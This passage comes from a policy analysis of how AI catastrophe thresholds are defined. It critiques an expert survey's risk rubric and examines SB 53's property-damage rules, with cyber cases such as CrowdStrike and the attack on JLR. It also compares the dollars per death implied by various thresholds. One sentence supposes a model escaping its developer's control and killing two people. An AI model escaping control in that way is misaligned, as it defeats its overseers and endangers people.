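The intervals show how much the averages might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not how close the experts are to the truth. The five intervals overlap, so the survey gives little reason to treat the order of the top risks as settled. The interval for false information extends below 10 percent, so the count of 18 risks above that line could easily have been a little different. Saeri and colleagues describe 10 percent as a reference point for comparing the risks, and warn that small changes to the rubric could move some of them across it.

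With mitigations, the mean severity of every risk fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Five risks still had more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. No risk fell below 5 percent. The chance fell most for risks that started high, which may be because experts thought those risks easier to reduce, or just because a risk at 20 percent has further to fall than one at 10 percent. The survey cannot separate the two explanations.

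The 24 percentages do not add up to the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap and the team did not ask for that overall chance. If an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon, the event could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Experts also disagreed about how to treat underlying causes. One gave governance failure a 40 percent chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms. Another gave lack of transparency a low chance of harm because other risks on the list already covered its consequences.

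The percentages may also be too high. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and each rated risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues note that such experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. People worried about AI may have been more willing to take part.

The survey's results are hard to compare with other forecasts because the thresholds differ. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by 2030. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms, but the Metaculus question they cite as an example has a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. Its death threshold is a thousand times lower than the survey's and its financial threshold is twice as high, so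 similar percentages would not show that the two groups agree.

The team argues that many risk management frameworks, including US guidelines on dam safety, would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The comparison is convincing for a risk that might kill a million people, but less so for one that would most likely reach the top level through $100 billion of losses spread across the world economy, and the survey's percentages combine both kinds of risk.

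In a separate question that did not use the rubric, all 272 experts could choose up to three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent, followed by power centralisation at 23.5 percent. Both also ranked near the top for severity. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. The team suggests that people may notice that risk more, or that it worries them for reasons the rubric does not capture. The second explanation would fit the rubric's lack of a column for psychological harm.

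### The $100 billion level

The team first set the catastrophic level for financial loss at $10 billion. Six experts then tested the survey, explaining their reasoning aloud as they answered, and found that level too low. Some risks already exceed it, such as cybercrime, which does so every year by existing estimates. Research on global catastrophes also tends to use thresholds of $100 billion or more, so the team raised the level to $100 billion.

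However, the survey left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. The property damage column has the same gap. One expert asked which category to choose for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, and others presumably had to guess. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap and explain that a sixth level would have made the survey more tiring without adding much precision. Extending "severe" to $100 billion would have closed the gap without a sixth level.

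A larger problem, which shows in the experts' comments, is that the survey's rubric does not make clear whether the $100 billion had to come from one event or could build up over five years. California's law specifies a single incident, while the survey asked about harm "over the next 5 years". In comments on cyberattacks, scams and false information, at least one expert wrote of a catastrophic level of $20 billion, which is $100 billion divided by five, and twice described it as a yearly figure.

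On this reading, raising the level achieved much less than the team intended. The team had rejected $10 billion because some existing harms already cost more than that each year, but a harm costing $20 billion a year would still count as a catastrophe. According to one comment, attacks involving AI already cost far more than this. An expert who believes that should put nearly all 100 points for cyberattacks on "catastrophic", and would be describing the present rather than a future disaster. The panel's average was 21 percent, so most experts probably did not answer this way, but a few who did could have raised the average noticeably.

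Another expert objected that the rubric counts losses but not the gains that come with them. If 1 million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion in pay, which would count as a catastrophe even if everyone else became richer. Inequality and unemployment was one of the five risks that stayed above 10 percent with mitigations. Lost wages are a more obvious way for it to reach the catastrophe threshold than a million deaths, though the survey did not record which of these experts had in mind.

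In a third comment, an expert asked what the harm should be compared with, giving the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the realistic alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients could not get either, it is unclear how many of the deaths to blame on the formula. The rubric has the same problem with environmental harm, which one expert described as already severe before AI added to it. Experts who count all the harm in an area will give higher numbers than those who count only what AI adds.

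### Authoritarian takeover and lock-in

In the rubric's column for democratic norms, an authoritarian takeover counts as "severe", the same level as a few hundred deaths or a $100 million loss. The top level, "catastrophic", requires democracy to collapse globally or authoritarian rule to become locked in, which usually means that nobody can realistically remove it. The rubric does not define lock-in, and it is unclear whether lock-in must be global, so an expert who expected a permanent dictatorship in one large country could reasonably have chosen either level.

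Other columns may raise the rating. The privacy column counts a "total surveillance state" as catastrophic and does not require it to be global. If a new regime used AI to watch its whole population, an expert who checked every column would have had to rate the takeover as catastrophic, while one who checked only democratic norms would have rated it "severe". Some experts probably did check just one column. In a comment on disinformation and surveillance, one explained that they had used democratic norms because it seemed the most relevant.

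Saeri and colleagues are more concerned about the top row, because lock-in may belong nearer 100 million deaths than 1 million. If it does, the error would affect comparisons between catastrophes, but not the survey's estimated chances of catastrophe, because lock-in already counts as one. Mean severity cannot go above 5, so a risk that might lead to permanent global dictatorship gets no more weight than one that might cost $100 billion.

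How the rubric classifies an ordinary takeover matters more for the main result. Someone who thinks that the end of democracy in a country of 300 million people is as bad as a million deaths would want the rubric to count it as a catastrophe. If it had, the estimates for power centralisation and disinformation could have been higher and should not have been lower. The size of any increase is unknown because the survey combined takeovers with every other "severe" outcome.

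The team knew that its comparisons were contestable. In describing its methods, it asks how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression and the undermining of democratic institutions. It doesn't argue for any answer, but the rubric implies one by putting this harm in the same row as 1 to 99 casualties.

The team argues that it needed a common scale to compare 24 very different risks, and that leaving out harms without a natural unit would have been worse. It chose the best rubric it could find, adjusted it after the pilot, and thinks that doing better would take a separate study of the anchors. This is a reasonable defence of using a rubric, because without one each expert would have applied a private definition of catastrophe and nobody could have checked what the averages meant. The defence is weaker for the highest-level rule. The team could have asked for separate estimates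 of deaths, money and institutional damage, at least for the few highest-ranked risks, although the experts already had a long survey to complete.

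## What counts as a billion dollars of damage?

The cost of a disaster depends on which losses the analyst counts. One total may cover only wrecked buildings and equipment, while another adds lost production, suppliers' losses and harm to ecosystems. This choice can determine whether an event passes a threshold such as California's $1 billion. In 2025 a cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated $2.55 billion, but most of that was lost income from cars that were never built, and it is unclear whether such income would count as property under California's law.

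### Adding up the losses

Loss accounts separate damage to assets from lost output. Assets are things people own, such as buildings, machines and crops, and output is what people produce with them. A factory fire destroys assets and stops output until someone rebuilds. A cyberattack may stop output for weeks without damaging any machines.

Adding lost income to property damage can count the same loss twice. Suppose a factory's machines would earn $100 million a year for ten years and then wear out. With interest rates at 5 percent, that future income is worth about $772 million today, so a buyer would pay about that much for the machines. If a fire destroys them and nobody replaces them, the owner has lost $772 million. An analyst who adds the value of the lost income to the price of the machines gets about $1.5 billion, which moves the loss from below California's billion-dollar threshold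 to well above it.

If the owner installs new machines after a year, the account can include their cost and the income lost while the factory stood idle. It can't include the income of later years, because the new machines will earn it. (It should also subtract something for the extra year that the new machines will last.)

Analysts can make a similar mistake by adding up lost sales along a supply chain. If a carmaker fails to sell a $50,000 car and its suppliers fail to sell the $30,000 of parts that would have gone into it, the lost sales add up to $80,000. But the price of the car includes the parts, so the economy has lost at most $50,000 of output. Analysts can avoid this by counting each firm's lost profit plus the costs it has to pay anyway, such as rent. The loss is smaller if the factory later works overtime to build the missing cars.

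Analysts usually call damage where a disaster strikes "direct" and knock-on losses elsewhere "indirect", but they don't use the terms consistently. In Climate Central's *Time Series*, a record of US weather disasters, direct losses are mainly damage to physical things such as buildings, vehicles, roads and crops. *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), by the insurance firm Parametrix, also gives a figure for direct losses from a 2024 software outage, but there the term means lost revenue and increased expenses, according to the Society of Actuaries article *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

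Insured losses are easier to find, because insurers keep records of claims, but they may be a small part of the total. Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of the outage's cost to large companies, which bear the first part of any loss themselves and buy policies with low limits. Rebuilding costs, by contrast, usually exceed the damage because they reflect current prices and may include better protection against the next disaster, according to *Data Structure and Content Description*, the manual for the international disaster database EM-DAT.

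A damage total can depend heavily on which losses are counted. *From billions to trillions*, in which the UN disaster agency (UNDRR) announced its 2025 assessment, puts the direct costs of disasters worldwide at about $202 billion a year. Including cascading effects and damage to ecosystems raises the figure to over $2.3 trillion, more than 11 times as much. The ratio must vary a great deal between disasters, but if it held for a single event, $90 million of direct damage would be enough to pass $1 billion once these wider losses were included.

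### What disaster databases include

EM-DAT has no money level. Under EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, a disaster enters the database if it meets any one of three conditions:

- at least 10 people are dead or missing
- at least 100 people are injured, homeless or otherwise affected
- a government declares an emergency or there is a call for international help

A dollar threshold would work badly with EM-DAT's data. According to the database's manual, economic losses are "largely underreported" and figures tend to exist only for large disasters in countries with insurance. An empty cell can mean no loss or an unknown one. Counts of people are rough too, since staff enter a report of "hundreds" injured as 200. EM-DAT also leaves out conflict, violence and terrorism, so it would not record many of the deliberate attacks that AI laws are meant to prevent.

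The US series of billion-dollar weather and climate disasters lists events since 1980 that caused at least $1 billion of direct losses, insured or not, after adjustment for inflation. It leaves out health costs, environmental damage, any money value for deaths, and wider supply-chain losses. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) ran the series until May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that the agency would stop updating it, according to the Los Angeles news outlet LAist. Climate Central, a nonprofit research group, took over the data that July and has continued the series.

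The inflation adjustment changes the record every year. Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters in 2025* (2026) puts the cost of that year's 23 disasters at about $115.0 billion in 2025 dollars. The group's current table gives $118.38 billion for the same disasters in 2026 dollars. The adjustment can also lift an old event over $1 billion and add it to the list.

Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* listed 453 events by September 2026. Over the last decade, one has struck every 16 days on average, compared with every 82 days in the 1980s. The 23 disasters of 2025 killed 276 people, directly or indirectly, so at most five could have killed more than 50. These figures leave out serious injuries, which California's count includes, but the $1 billion threshold still seems much easier to reach than the 50-person one, at least for American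 weather.

### What property damage means in SB 53

California's SB 53, as reproduced in the policy database AGORA, counts "damage to, or loss of, property", whether tangible or intangible. Burnt buildings and broken machines clearly qualify. Intangible property presumably includes money in bank accounts and cryptocurrency, and perhaps data and trade secrets. If a model acting alone stole $1.2 billion of cryptocurrency, the victims would have lost property, even though an economist might call the theft a transfer that destroyed nothing.

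Lost output is the hard case. If a factory stands idle for a month, its owner loses income but still has the factory. That income would not count under a narrow reading of SB 53, but a wide reading would treat being unable to use property as a kind of damage to it.

Other areas of law give the wide reading some support. In Alaska, the owner of damaged equipment can recover money for loss of use during repairs as well as for the damage, according to a state-by-state chart by the law firm White and Williams. That rule supports the wide reading most strongly where something was damaged. The website My Construction Expert describes an insurance case about a nightclub that lost its city permit. The insurer argued that its policy covered property damage and that the owner of the premises had lost only an intangible right, but an appeals court ruled for coverage. Insurance policies have their own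 definitions, though, so the case is only a weak guide to SB 53.

SB 53 includes an instruction to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, which favours the wide reading. But the vetoed SB 1047 counted "damage" from cyberattacks without limiting it to property, so the narrower wording of SB 53 may mean that the legislature wanted to leave out purely economic losses.

SB 53 does not count a loss in the value of equity, meaning ownership shares in a company. If hackers cost a bank $300 million and its market value then falls by $5 billion, the $5 billion is excluded. The law gives no reason, but avoiding double counting would be a good one. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, so adding the fall in the share price to the lost profits would count the same loss twice, as in the factory example. Share prices can also drop in a panic and recover within days.

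SB 53 requires all the damage to come from a single incident but does not define "incident". SB 1047 expressly covered a "series of cyberattacks". Suppose a model attacks 40 companies in a month and costs each of them $30 million. The total is $1.2 billion, but the developer could argue that there were 40 incidents, each far below the threshold.

### Three cyber events

The losses from three recent cyber events show how these rules might work. None was an AI incident under SB 53. A faulty software update caused the first and hackers caused the other two, and there is no evidence that a frontier model did any of the things the law lists. The last column of the table covers only the $1 billion threshold.

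| Event | Estimated cost | What the estimate covers | More than $1 billion of property damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | $5.4 billion | Lost revenue and extra expenses at the largest US companies, except Microsoft | Probably only if lost income counts |
| Attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, April 2025 | £270 million to £440 million | Losses in the UK | No, even as one event |
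| Attack on JLR, August 2025 | £1.9 billion ($2.55 billion) | Losses in the UK, mostly lost output | Only if lost output counts |

The CrowdStrike outage began when an update to the company's security software disrupted Windows computers around the world. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, modeled the losses of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. It found that the outage disrupted 124 of the 499 companies it studied. Healthcare companies lost the most, $1.94 billion, and airlines lost $0.86 billion. The true total was probably higher than the estimate, which leaves out smaller companies and knock-on effects. Insured losses were between $0.54 billion and $1.08 billion, so an analyst who looked only at insurance claims might not have called the outage a billion-dollar event.

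It is doubtful that most of the $5.4 billion would count under SB 53, because the airlines still had their planes and the hospitals still had their equipment. A court might accept that a computer that won't start is damaged property, and the cost of repairing it would then count. The court might also add the revenue lost until the computer worked again, as courts do for loss of use. The total would probably exceed $1 billion only if that lost revenue were included.

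The estimates for the two British cases come from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body that began grading cyber events in February 2025. Its totals include lost business, data recovery, extortion payments and losses further down the supply chain. They leave out fines, legal liability and apology payments, partly because these often only move a cost from one party to another, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks*.

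The Centre put the JLR attack in category 3 of 5, which covers UK losses of £1 billion to £5 billion, according to Security Affairs' *Cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover inflicts $2.5B loss on UK economy*. Computer Weekly reports that the Centre gave the CrowdStrike outage the same grade. A loss just large enough to count as catastrophic in California would therefore fall near the boundary between categories 2 and 3.

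The attack on JLR stopped production at its main UK plants for about five weeks. Each week the company built nearly 5,000 fewer vehicles and lost £108 million in fixed costs and profit, according to the modelling described in ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack…*. That makes about £540 million over the five weeks. The Centre's total of £1.9 billion also includes recovery work and the losses of suppliers and dealers, but not any ransom.

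Whether such an attack would pass California's level depends almost entirely on whether lost output counts. $1 billion is 39 percent of the £1.9 billion total at the exchange rate in Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* (2025). The Centre attributed the "vast majority" of the cost to lost manufacturing at JLR and its suppliers, so the remaining costs are very unlikely to reach that share. JLR (2026) reported only £64 million of costs related to the incident in its accounts for the last three months of 2025, though that figure leaves out the first month after the attack. If lost output counts, the attack passes easily, even at £1.6 billion, the bottom of the Centre's range.

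Whether damage reaches $1 billion can depend on what counts as a single incident. The Centre graded the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op as one event, and National Technology News' *Cyber attacks on M&S and Co-op classified as Category 2 Systemic Event* mentions that one attacker had claimed responsibility. The attacks' combined cost was well below $1 billion, so grouping them would not have mattered under SB 53. If each had cost $600 million, they would have passed the threshold only if counted together.

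### Inflation and growth

A fixed threshold of $1 billion becomes easier to reach as prices rise. If they rise by 3 percent a year, about the rate implied by Climate Central's restatement of the 2025 losses, damage that costs $744 million today will cost about $1 billion in ten years. Damage that costs $554 million today will reach that level in twenty years.

SB 1047 would have raised its dollar thresholds every year from 2026, in line with California's consumer prices. SB 53 has no such clause, so unless the legislature acts, inflation will steadily reduce the real financial loss that the law treats as equal to 50 casualties.

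If the economy also grows by 2 percent a year after inflation, $1 billion will be only 61 percent as large relative to the economy in ten years as it is now. A larger economy also has more property for disasters to damage. Billion-dollar disasters in the United States cost an average of $22.6 billion a year in the 1980s and $102.0 billion a year in the 2010s, both adjusted for inflation. Climate Central attributes the rise partly to more frequent and intense extreme weather and partly to the growing number of people, homes and businesses exposed to it. Cyberattacks will probably also do more damage as companies come to depend on more software.

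Whether a threshold should rise with the economy depends on its purpose. If it is meant to mark a fixed amount of destruction, adjusting for inflation is enough, because the adjusted sum will always pay for roughly the same number of houses. If it is meant to mark events that a society would struggle to recover from, it should probably rise with national income too.

### Rich and poor countries

A loss of $1 billion is also more serious for a small economy than a large one, which matters for SB 53 because its threshold doesn't depend on where the harm occurs. That sum is about 0.003 percent of a year's output in a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the United States, but 20 percent in a $5 billion economy. The UN's 2025 assessment found that the costs of disasters, and the debts they create, fall disproportionately on developing countries.

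A disaster in a poor country is less likely to cause $1 billion of damage, because property there is cheaper. A disaster that destroys homes worth $400,000 each reaches $1 billion after 2,500 homes, but one that destroys homes worth $10,000 each reaches it only after 100,000. When EM-DAT's staff know only how many homes a disaster destroyed, they assume three people per home in industrialised countries and five in developing ones. On those assumptions, the first disaster leaves 7,500 people homeless and the second leaves 500,000. Poor records make the problem worse, since a loss that nobody has estimated can't be shown to exceed $1 billion.

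A threshold set as a share of national output would treat the two countries more evenly, but it would be hard to apply to a cyberattack that spread across fifty countries. Someone would have to decide whether to compare the loss with each country's output or with the combined output of all fifty. EM-DAT's criterion of a call for international help doesn't involve money, but it depends partly on whether a government is willing to ask.

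## How many dollars equal a death?

US transport officials value preventing one death at $14.2 million. Dividing a catastrophe threshold's money level by its death level gives an implied exchange rate, which ranges from $100,000 per death in the survey by Saeri and colleagues to $200 million in a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The people who set these levels probably never intended such rates, but the rates still affect which kinds of event count as catastrophes.

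### The value of a statistical life

The $14.2 million is a value of a statistical life. This is the amount people will spend on small reductions in their risk of death, divided by the number of deaths those reductions should prevent on average.

Economists often estimate the dollar value of a death from wages. They compare jobs with different death rates, allow for differences in education, experience and industry, and work out how much more the dangerous jobs pay. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a given year, and each earns $1,420 more for it. On average, the extra risk will kill one of them that year, and together they receive an extra $14.2 million, so the estimate is $14.2 million per death. This figure is the sum of what the workers were paid to accept small risks, and none of them agreed to die for that amount.

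Other economists use surveys, which might ask people how much they would pay for a safety device that cuts their yearly risk of death from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. An average answer of $900 implies a value of $9 million per death prevented. Purchases can also serve as evidence. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) lists them, along with job choices, as private decisions in which safety matters.

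One weakness of wage-based estimates is that workers may misjudge how dangerous a job is. Those who take dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than other people do. Surveys can include people without jobs, but respondents often offer about the same amount for a large cut in risk as for a small one, so the dollar figure per death depends partly on the size of the cut in the question.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the current US figure as $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises the figure with prices and real incomes, since people tend to pay more for safety as they get richer. If a $50 million road barrier is expected to prevent five deaths, its benefit is $71 million, which exceeds its cost.

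*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) describes the value as the rate at which someone trades income for a small change in risk. It isn't the price of a particular person's life, and it doesn't extend to large changes in risk. A worker who accepts $1,420 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would not usually accept $7.1 million for a 1 in 2 risk, and someone facing certain death might give up everything they own to avoid it. People also respond differently to victims they can identify, so a town may spend far more to rescue one trapped miner than on a safety rule that saves one miner on average. British regulators avoid some of the confusion by using the term "value of prevented fatality".

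The method also works less well for very large death tolls. A million deaths spread across the world would mean a risk of about 1 in 8,000 for each person, which is close to the risks in wage studies. If all the deaths were in the United States, the risk would be about 1 in 340. At $14.2 million per life, the average American would have to pay about $42,000 to remove that risk, and many could not. The method stops making sense for human extinction. Rheinberger and Treich cite a calculation by Richard Posner, who multiplied 12 billion people by $28 million each and got $336 quadrillion, thousands of times what the world produces in a year.

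### Implied exchange rates

The table shows how many dollars per death several thresholds imply. The last column converts each money level into deaths at $14.2 million per life. Where a threshold uses a word such as "thousands" instead of a number, the table uses the smallest round number that fits.

| Threshold | Death level | Money level | Implied dollars per death | Deaths worth the money level |
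|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus question | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million | 14,000 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million | 14,000 |
| UK National Risk Register | 1,000 | £20 billion (about $27 billion) | $27 million | 1,900 |
| California SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million | 70 |
| New York RAISE Act, as first signed | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | 70 |
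| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million | $10 trillion | $1 million | 700,000 |
| Saeri and colleagues, "severe" | 100 | $100 million | $1 million | 7 |
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 | 7,000 |

The rates in the two state laws are closest to the official value, with New York's below it and California's above. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework follows California's levels, so it has the same rate. The two state laws and OpenAI's older policy count serious injuries as well as deaths, so their rates are per death or serious injury. The older policy's rate is also very rough, because the policy gives only "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars. The rate would be $22 million if those meant 9,000 people and $200 billion, and $450 million if they meant 2,000 people and $900 billion.

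In the introduction to their edited volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković say that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss would count as a global catastrophe, and that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion would not. They describe the cases in between as vague. Both pairs of numbers imply $1 million per death, which may only reflect a preference for powers of ten.

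The survey's catastrophic level, a million deaths or $100 billion, implies a value of $100,000 per death, the furthest of its levels below the official $14.2 million. At the official value, $100 billion is worth about 7,000 deaths. Making the two match would require lowering the death level to 7,000 or raising the money level to $14.2 trillion, nearly half of annual US output. Preventing 500,000 deaths, which the survey counts as "severe", would be worth 71 times as much at the official value as preventing a "catastrophic" loss of $100 billion.

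An American value may be wrong for a survey about the whole world. If the value is proportional to income, and average income is about $88,000 in the United States and $14,000 worldwide, the world value would be about $2.3 million per death. Then $100 billion would equal around 44,000 deaths, still far fewer than a million. A value of $100,000 per death would suit only a country where the average income is about $600 a year. Many people would also reject valuing the prevention of a death less in a poor country, and if the American value is used for everyone, $100 billion again equals 7,000 deaths.

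If an event's damage and deaths grow in proportion, it reaches the money level first when its damage per death exceeds the threshold's implied rate. A lower implied rate therefore means that more events reach the money level first. On Climate Central's figures, the billion-dollar weather disasters that hit the United States in 2025 caused about $417 million of damage per death. That is higher than every rate in the table, so a disaster that grew in those proportions would reach the money level first under any of these thresholds. An epidemic that cost $5 million per death would reach California's death level first, at 50 deaths and $250 million. Under the survey's levels, it would reach the money level first, after 20,000 deaths.

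### Did anyone intend these rates?

Lawmakers could fairly object that they never meant to price a death. An either-or threshold needs two levels of harm that are each bad enough to justify a legal duty, and lawmakers can set them without deciding whether they are equally bad.

The implied dollars per death can change for reasons unrelated to the value of a life. When New York amended its RAISE Act, the casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50 and the money threshold stayed at $1 billion, so the implied rate doubled. There is no sign that legislators had come to value lives twice as much. Saeri and colleagues first set their catastrophic money threshold at $10 billion, which implied only $10,000 per death. They later raised it to $100 billion, mainly because some existing harms already passed the lower threshold, and the implied rate rose tenfold for reasons that had nothing to do with deaths.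 OpenAI has two policies in force with different rates, about $100 million and $20 million per death, because it wrote one of them to comply with the law.

The objection is right about what people intended, and it is mostly a good defence of a law like California's. If 50 casualties and $1 billion of damage are both worth planning for, a developer can plan for both and has little need to know which is worse. The mismatch would matter more if a regulator had to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of danger.

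The defence works less well for the survey, which used its levels to compare risks. An expert who thought a $100 billion loss was much less serious than a million deaths had no way to show it. An event that killed a million people would usually also cost far more than $100 billion, so it would reach both levels. But cyberattacks, fraud and unemployment can cause enormous losses with few deaths, so for these risks the money level may decide the result.

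A loss of $100 billion is about 0.3 percent of a year's output in the United States, and the country's weather disasters cost more than that in 2025 without causing anything like a collapse. The rubric nonetheless describes this level as "Economic collapse to global economic collapse". The survey team would therefore find it hard to defend $100 billion as the point at which losses threaten the whole economy, whatever they are worth in lives.

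Even if a legislature matched its two levels, they would not stay matched. The Department of Transportation's value has risen by about 3.5 percent a year since 2012. At that pace, it will reach $20 million in about 2035, when California's 50 deaths will be worth $1 billion. After that, the law will imply a value per death below the official one, unless the legislature raises the money level or lowers the number of casualties.

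### A thousand deaths at once

Multiplying deaths by a fixed dollar value treats 1,000 deaths in one disaster the same as 1,000 deaths in separate accidents. A threshold of 50 deaths per incident would include the disaster but none of the accidents, because each accident kills only one person. One possible reason for treating them differently is that people find deaths worse when they happen together.

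Rheinberger and Treich call this catastrophe aversion and define it using risks with the same expected number of deaths. A danger that will certainly kill 10 people and one that has a 1 percent chance of killing 1,000 both cause 10 deaths on average, but a catastrophe-averse person prefers the first because the number of deaths varies less. Someone who prefers the second is catastrophe accepting.

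Avoiding large disasters can conflict with sharing risk fairly, as Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Suppose officials can either expose one person in a group of 100 to certain death or give each of the 100 an independent 1 percent chance of dying. Both options cause one death on average, and the second is fairer. But under the second option there is a 37 percent chance that nobody dies, a 37 percent chance that one person dies, and a 26 percent chance that two or more die. Keeney proved that anyone who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, and who favours equal risks, must prefer an uncertain number of deaths to a certain number with the same average.

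The proof assumes that each person's risk is independent of everyone else's. If the officials drew lots, each person would have a 1 percent chance of dying and exactly one would die. A lottery removes the conflict in this case, although many people would still object to choosing a victim.

Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked people about a similar choice, between the certain death of one person, not yet identified, and independent risks for everyone. Of 118 people, 100 approved of the certain death, which suggests catastrophe aversion. But when other researchers later repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

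Most of the other surveys are also evidence against catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of choices about deaths. Thirteen show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed. In one study, 222 people compared a single accident on the London Underground that killed 25 to 30 people with separate accidents that killed the same number in total. Sixty-seven percent thought the separate accidents were worse, and 20 percent thought the single accident was.

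Some of these results are weaker than the count suggests. In one study, people had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a 10 percent risk of death, or give half the islanders a 5 percent risk and the other half 15 percent. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal risks. This counts as catastrophe acceptance because equal risks make the death toll more variable, but only slightly (a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths instead of 2.96). The participants were almost certainly thinking about fairness.

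The wording of a question also affects people's choices. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would certainly save 200 people, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. 72 percent chose the certain option when the question described the results as lives saved, but 78 percent chose the gamble when it described them as deaths.

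Officials may differ from the public. In one study, 22 senior French administrators showed strong catastrophe aversion, though their responsibility for local safety may have influenced their answers. Some European regulators also build aversion into F/N diagrams, which limit how often accidents of each size may happen. A neutral limit would require accidents with ten times as many deaths to be ten times rarer, while an averse one might require them to be a hundred times rarer.

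Another way to express the same attitude is to give an accident with N deaths a weight of N to the power α. If α is 1.2, a single accident with 1,000 deaths counts as much as about 4,000 separate deaths. If α is 0.84, Rheinberger's estimate from a study of road accidents, it counts as much as about 330. That study involved one to six deaths a year, so applying its result to 1,000 deaths is a large extrapolation.

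*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) rejects all such formulas, whatever the value of α, partly because an accident also gives people information about future danger. A small accident with a new technology may alarm people more than a large accident with a familiar one, because it suggests that worse could follow. If a model escaped its developer's control and killed two people, the main concern would probably be what the next model might do. This argument supports California's lower thresholds for reporting some incidents, but it doesn't justify setting the catastrophe threshold at 50 deaths.

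The survey's rubric gives each death less weight as the toll rises, from an implied $1 million per death at 100 deaths to $100,000 at a million deaths. If a dollar of loss matters equally at every scale, this corresponds to an α of 0.75, which is strong catastrophe acceptance. The team gives no sign of having intended this. The pattern resembles psychophysical numbing, in which each additional death affects people less as the total grows.

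Most of the survey evidence involves fewer than 1,000 deaths, so it is of little use for setting a threshold of a million. Losses that large also justify extra aversion for reasons that don't apply to a train crash. A country that loses most of its doctors or its government in one week may be unable to look after the survivors. The US president and vice-president avoid travelling together for a similar reason. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues that losing 200 million Americans would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. Anyone who agrees should give more weight to each death in the largest disasters, which would make the survey's rate of $100,000 even harder to defend.

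### Injuries and years of life

California's law counts a serious injury the same as a death, but the U.S. Department of Transportation values injuries at a fraction of a death. An injury it classes as "serious" counts for about a tenth of a death, and a "critical" one for about six-tenths. On that scale, 50 serious injuries are valued at about $75 million, far below the law's $1 billion threshold for property damage. The law may define "serious" differently, but its casualty threshold can still cover very different amounts of harm.

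Counting deaths also ignores age. If 50 people die with 50 years of life ahead of them, they lose 2,500 years, while 50 people with 10 years ahead of them lose 500. Governments usually ignore this difference when they put a dollar value on a death. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in 2024 that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate, but withdrew it in February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk (2026).

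The economist Ilan Noy has proposed an index that measures all disaster losses in years of life. It adds the years lost through deaths, a smaller allowance for people injured or otherwise affected, and property damage. To convert damage into years, Noy divides it by the country's average income per person, then scales the result down because people spend only part of their lives earning. Before this scaling, $1 billion of damage equals 12,500 years of income in a country where the average is $80,000, and 500,000 years where it is $2,000. The same loss therefore counts 40 times as much in the poorer country, which corrects much of the bias in a fixed dollar threshold.

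A threshold in life-years would be harder to use as a legal trigger. Officials would need the victims' ages and an estimate of how much longer each would have lived. In the first days after an attack, they might not even have a reliable count of the dead.

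## Can damage to institutions be measured?

Political scientists can measure how far a country's democracy has declined, and two research groups have set numerical thresholds for such declines. V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg, uses a fall of 0.1 on an index from 0 to 1. The Political Instability Task Force, which had US government funding, used a fall of six points within three years on a scale from −10 to +10. Both thresholds identify large political changes, but crossing either one doesn't mean that a catastrophe has occurred or that an AI system caused the change.

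### What would have to be measured

A measure has to capture how deep the damage goes, since a government that takes over one television station does less damage than one that also controls the courts and the counting of votes. It also has to account for the number of people governed. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives several world averages of V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index. The average that counts every country equally has fallen 10 percent from its 2012 peak, to its 1995 level, while the average weighted by population has fallen 30 percent from its 2003 peak, to its 1978 level.

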